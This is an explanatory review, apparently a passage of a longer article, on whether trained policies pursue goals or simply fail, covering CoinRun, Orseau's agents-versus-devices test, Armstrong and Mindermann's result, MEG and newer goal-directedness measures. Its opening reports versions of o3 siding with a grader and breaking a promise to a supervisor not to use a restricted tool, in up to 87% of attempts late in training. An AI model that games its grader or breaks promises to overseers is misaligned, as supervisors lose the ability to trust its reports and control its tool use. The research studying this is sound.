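In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and the method failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must want to follow the law, and adopted the style. When the documents described two parties with conflicting preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please, at least on short Python tasks.

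Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between those parties changed comparatively little. This suggests that the later versions had not just become more obedient to anyone mentioned in the documents.

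The effect was larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it then needed to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and a leadership that prefers honesty, while the other set reversed the two.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
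|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so even the early gap is too large to be chance. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks. It may already have assumed this about the grader, or training may simply have made it determined to finish tasks. The drop to 9% is more informative, because the model became mostly honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost.

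The comparison depends on the two sets of documents being equally persuasive. The researchers matched their length, number and tone, but acknowledge that some other difference could have made one set more persuasive. They also found that models did not always recall the new beliefs while working on a task, which could hide a preference for the grader.

In CoinRun, a designer can discourage the proxy by moving the coin in some training levels. The paper warns that this may not work on a model that follows its grader, because the grader also decides the reward on any tasks the designer adds. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those tasks too, so training can't penalize it.

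## Testing whether behaviour is goal-directed at all

The tests so far work only if someone has guessed which proxy the agent might be following. They can't distinguish an agent that runs competently to a place nobody thought of scoring from one that is lost. Langosco and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a formal definition of goal misgeneralization that needs no named proxy. It compares the explanation that the agent was pursuing some goal with the explanation that it was following a fixed rule for reacting to its surroundings.

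### Agents and devices

The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work on how people explain behaviour. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights.

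Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by what it maximizes. Every system can be described both ways, so the question is which description predicts its behaviour better. Reinforcement learning usually uses "agent" more broadly, for any program that plays, so calling the program under test a policy is clearer.

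### The formal definition

Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a policy encountered and did in one episode. Langosco and colleagues define two probabilities for it:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

The terms are:

- *R* is a candidate reward function, and η_agt(*R*) is its prior, the weight it gets before anyone has watched the policy.
- p_agt(τ | *R*) is the probability of the trajectory if the policy were pursuing *R*.
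- *d* is a fixed rule for choosing actions, and η_dev(*d*) is its prior.
- p_dev(τ | *d*) is the probability of the trajectory if rule *d* were choosing the actions.

The mixtures p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ) are each a weighted average over every explanation of one kind. Under Definition 2.1 of the paper, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average for its trajectories in the changed environment.

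If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, the probability that the policy is an agent is:

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

The calculation also ranks the candidate goals, because the probability of each *R* given the trajectory is proportional to p_agt(τ | *R*) × η_agt(*R*). The tester can therefore include hundreds of goals without suspecting any in particular, but the ranking can't include a goal that is missing from the set.

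To calculate p_agt(τ | *R*), the tester has to assume how well an agent pursues its goal. Orseau and colleagues assume that it takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, they average over all values from 0 to 1, so an agent that pursues its goal clumsily can still count as goal-directed.

### An invented example of the calculation

Suppose a policy that can move in four directions walks ten steps right, to the end of a dead-end corridor. If its goal is the last square, each step was the only best action. For *T* such steps in a row, the average over ε is 1 / (*T* + 1), or 1/11 here.

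The devices in Orseau and colleagues' experiments react to the kind of square ahead and to their own last action. Suppose the square ahead was empty and the last action was "right" at every step. The device mixture then gives the ten steps a probability of:

3! × 10! / 13! = 1/286

With four candidate goals, each with a prior of 1/4, the agent mixture is about 1/44, and the probability that the policy is an agent is 0.87. With 400 candidate goals, the agent mixture drops to about 1/4,400 and the probability to 0.06, even though the policy behaved the same way. A longer list of goals makes it less likely that the tester has left out the right one, but it spreads the prior more thinly, so the tester needs more evidence to conclude that the policy is an agent.

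### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They chose a fixed start and a fixed goal, then drew a second start and goal at random for each trajectory. All four types of trajectory begin at the random start.

| Type | Where the true goal is | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Fixed place | Takes the shortest path to the goal |
| Goal misgeneralization | Random place | Takes the shortest path to the old, fixed place |
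| Capability failure | Fixed place | Moves at random for 50 steps, but follows the path from the fixed start to the goal if it comes across it |
| Robust | Random place | Takes the shortest path to the goal |

The third type imitates a policy that has memorized one route and is lost anywhere else.

The candidate goals were the true goal and every accessible square, all with the same prior. The devices reacted to the type of square they faced (empty, wall, start or goal), and every possible rule had the same prior. Because the probabilities are tiny, the results are given as negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

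| Type | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Reported P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

With natural logarithms, the last column follows from the other two:

P(agent) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log p_agt − (−log p_dev)))

For goal misgeneralization, the exponent is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9, which gives a probability above 0.9999. For the capability failure, the exponent is 72 − 69 = 3, which gives 1 / (1 + 20.1), or about 0.05. The paper reports 0.0674, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.63. Rounding to whole numbers can explain the gap.

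The capability failure was much less clear-cut than the other cases. Fifty random choices among four directions have a negative log-probability of 50 × ln(4), or 69.3. The device mixture explained the trajectory about as well as random choice would, and the agent mixture slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for 100 random steps, with 141.6 for devices and 144.1 for agents, compared with 138.6 for chance. In both experiments, the test favoured "device" by default, because neither mixture explained the behaviour well. A tester should therefore report both log-probabilities alongside the figure for chance, since the posterior alone doesn't show how poorly both mixtures fit.

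These trajectories also came from scripts written to be clear examples of each type. The test shows that the definition classifies ideal cases correctly, but not how it would classify trajectories from trained networks, which may be partly competent and may fail in more regular ways than a random walk.

### How the priors change the answer

In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, the classification depended on whether agents were assumed to have a single fixed goal. A policy headed for one balloon, then turned around before reaching it and went to another. The negative log-probability was 64.5 for devices and 92.1 for agents with a single fixed goal, so the policy counted as a device. When agents were allowed to switch goals occasionally, their figure fell to 30.3 and the policy counted as an agent. Langosco and colleagues did not allow switching, so a policy that switches goals partway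 could look incompetent under their assumptions.

The test can also make the reverse mistake and classify a stuck policy as an agent. Suppose a policy gets stuck and pushes against the same wall for 50 steps. If one of the 400 candidate goals rewards every step spent on that square, pushing against the wall is the best way to stay there. The agent mixture is about 1 / (51 × 400), or 1/20,400, and the device mixture is 1/23,426, so the policy would narrowly count as an agent, with a probability of 0.53.

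The definition might exclude the runner in CoinRun. Orseau and colleagues' test classified a policy that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, because a simple rule predicted all of its moves. "Move right, and jump when something is in the way" is also a simple rule, but it probably wouldn't predict a trained CoinRun policy's button presses very well, since the policy has to time its jumps around moving enemies. Langosco and colleagues did not calculate the mixtures for CoinRun, so this is a guess.

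They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that it is hard to choose a useful prior over goals. A program can work out the best action for every square and goal in a small grid, but CoinRun has far too many possible situations for that. A tester could instead train a new policy for each candidate reward and see how it behaves, but Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 GPU hours each, so 400 candidates would take about 12,000 GPU hours.

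### Why behaviour alone does not separate goals from competence

There is a deeper problem, which more computing power would not solve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy π:

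*p*(*R*) = π

The planner *p* contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π and has to work out both *p* and the reward *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that outputs π whatever the reward is.

Applied to a policy that runs right in CoinRun, their argument allows at least four explanations:

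| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Being further right | Pursues its reward competently |
| Collecting the coin | Runs right whatever the reward is |
| Pressing exactly the buttons that the policy presses | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Being further left | Does as badly as it can on its reward |

The first describes goal misgeneralization and the second a kind of incompetence. All four predict the same button presses on every possible level, so a tester cannot tell them apart by moving the coin, removing the wall or adding thousands of levels. More levels help if the tester assumes the policy is competent, as in the tests with moved coins.

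A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue as follows:

1. Any correct pair of planner and reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a small addition to become a program for the policy.
2. A program for the policy needs only a small addition to produce a degenerate pair, such as the policy's own buttons as the reward and a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward.
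3. A degenerate pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest correct pair.

We also cannot use simplicity to distinguish a planner that competently maximises a reward from one that minimises the negative of that reward, because the second description needs only two extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible description of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones, since it has to specify many human biases. This may not hold for games. "Runs right and is good at avoiding obstacles" is a short description, so a preference for simplicity might not count against it.

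*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is uniquely optimal for some environment and success condition. Even a policy that always jumps on the spot is therefore the best possible policy for some goal, so finding a goal that fits a policy is little evidence that the policy is goal-directed. If a tester always takes the network's most probable action, the resulting policy is deterministic and some goal will always fit it perfectly. Sampling actions from the same network generally does not give a deterministic policy.

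Langosco and colleagues avoid the problem by making two assumptions. They assume that the reward depends only on the policy's position, which rules out rewards for pressing particular buttons. They also assume that the agent usually takes the best action or makes unsystematic mistakes, which rules out a planner that ignores its reward. These assumptions are reasonable for a maze, but they can't be confirmed from the trajectories.

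### Replies to the objection

Readers of Mikulik's 2019 note, which proposed separate scales for capability and alignment, discussed the same problem in the comments. One asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. Someone suggested an image classifier that mislabels a picture, and the first reader asked why this wasn't a failure of the objective "classify pandas accurately".

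A better example was a robot whose search is too weak, in an unfamiliar setting, to find a good plan for the reward its designers wrote down. The commenter who suggested this admitted that we could always infer a different reward from the robot's behaviour and call the failure one of alignment, but thought this went too far. We know the reward because it is written in the robot's program, and we can watch the search fail.

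The first reader then asked why two scales were better than one if nobody could separate planner and reward. The commenter replied that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown only that the separation needs additional assumptions, not that it is impossible, and that "we have additional information all the time". People can often tell incompetence from bad intentions, and researchers can run experiments such as fine-tuning, where they train a finished system a little more and see what changes.

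This reply is persuasive for games, because testers know far more about a CoinRun policy than an observer knows about a stranger. They know what it was rewarded for and where the coin was, and they can train it further with a reward for collecting moved coins. If it starts collecting them after very little practice, it already had the skill and lacked only the goal. The ACE agent with the human choice fits this pattern, since after brief training on moved coins it collected many more of them than the standard agent. But that training was not designed to test skill, and other parts of the method may have contributed.

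The commenter also argued for keeping the two scales so that researchers can tell capability failures, which may disappear as systems grow, from alignment failures, which may get worse.

### Counting the training steps of a replacement

William_S, under Mikulik's note, proposes measuring capability without deciding in advance what the policy should be doing. A tester would use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from the policy's behaviour, then count the training steps a new system needs to do equally well on that reward. Needing more steps would indicate that the original policy was more capable.

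The count would help with the policy stuck against a wall. The inferred reward might be "stay on this square", but a new system would learn to do that almost at once, so the stuck policy would get a low capability score. A new system would take much longer to match the CoinRun runner, because it would have to learn to survive the obstacles.

William_S liked that the method relied less on human judgement than other measures. But inferring the reward brings back the problem of separating goal from competence. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* explains that inferring a reward requires a model of how behaviour follows from it, usually one in which the agent acts optimally or makes a certain kind of random error. If the model is wrong, the inferred reward may be systematically wrong too. The number of steps also depends on the training algorithm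 and on how often the inferred reward occurs, so it can only compare policies under the same training conditions. Neither the comment nor the replies report a trial of the method.

### Measures from 2024 to 2026

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a scale. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy's actions:

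MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(action) − ln(1 / number of actions))]

π_β is a model policy that gives higher probability to actions with higher expected reward, and β sets how strongly expected reward affects those probabilities. MEG uses the β that makes π_β the best predictor of the real policy. The sum runs over the decisions in an episode, and E is the average over the real policy's episodes.

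In the paper's simplest example, a mouse chooses between left and right, and one side has cheese. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19. A mouse that always goes to it has a MEG of ln(2), or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets 0.69, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as reliably.

MacDermott and colleagues also calculate MEG for an unknown goal by searching a class of reward functions for the one that best predicts the policy's behaviour. They tested both versions on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. When they enlarged the goal area, MEG for the stated goal fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it. MEG for an unknown goal stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described this well. Success at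 an easy goal is similarly weak evidence in CoinRun, where the agent that moved right collected more than half of the moved coins without looking for them.

MEG depends on which variables the tester considers. If the tester considered only the coin, MEG would probably be low for a CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level when the coin is elsewhere. On ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end, MEG could not distinguish pursuing the coin from pursuing the end of the level. MacDermott and colleagues leave distinguishing true goals from correlated ones to later work. They also warn that MEG may be intractable to calculate in large environments.

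Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that required less computation. They generated some policies that were nearly optimal for randomly chosen rewards and others that were random, then trained a classifier to tell them apart. In 10,000 small random environments, the most informative feature was whether a policy took actions that left it where it was. Goal-directed policies did this less often, so a policy pushing against a wall would probably get a low score. Xu and Rivera also tried the approach on games from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard environments, and on the language model LLaMA-2-7B.

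*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to separating goals from competence. It measures a model's abilities on separate parts of a task, works out how well the model could do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compares this with the model's actual performance. A score of 1 means full use of its abilities and 0 means random performance, so a model with weak abilities can still score 1. The experiments used Blocksworld, where models build towers out of blocks. The method would be hard to apply to CoinRun because an ordinary CoinRun policy takes no instructions, so a tester can't ask it to carry out one part of a task as they could with a language model.

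Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in grids where it had to reach a goal square. They changed the grids without changing the difficulty, by mirroring them, rotating them, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to performance. A mirrored CoinRun level would put the coin on the left, which could expose a policy that relies on the coin's usual position, but a policy might also fail there because the mirrored images look unfamiliar.

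Arghal and colleagues also placed a useless key in some grids. The model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. This resembles Keys and Chests, except that here the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid showing the positions of the model and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Such a probe could help separate a policy that represents the goal in the wrong place from one that represents its position correctly but goes elsewhere.

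Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result shows only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. They ask, for example, whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they call their probability subjective. In practice, a tester needs to know whether a goal predicts what the policy will do on new levels, and Brown and Young's scores showed that such predictions can succeed in simple mazes. But the same ambiguity as in the mouse example arose in the mazes where the reward was a yellow line, because training could not show whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

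None of these papers reports running its measure on CoinRun, Obstacle Tower or the Procgen games.

| Source | What it compares | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Goals and fixed rules as explanations | Small gridworld |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Predictions from a goal and from chance | CliffWorld |
| Xu and Rivera | Policies built for rewards and less goal-directed ones | Small random environments, Gym games, a language model |
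| *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* | Actual performance and what the model's abilities allow | Blocksworld |
| Arghal and colleagues | Actions, optimal actions and internal maps | Text-based grids |

A smaller version of Langosco and colleagues' test would be feasible in CoinRun. A tester could train one policy to collect coins anywhere, one to reach the end wall and one to keep moving right, then check which best predicts the actions of the policy under test. At 30 GPU hours per training run, this would take about 90 GPU hours. But the tester would again have to name the proxies in advance, and a poor match with all three could mean either incompetence or a fourth goal.
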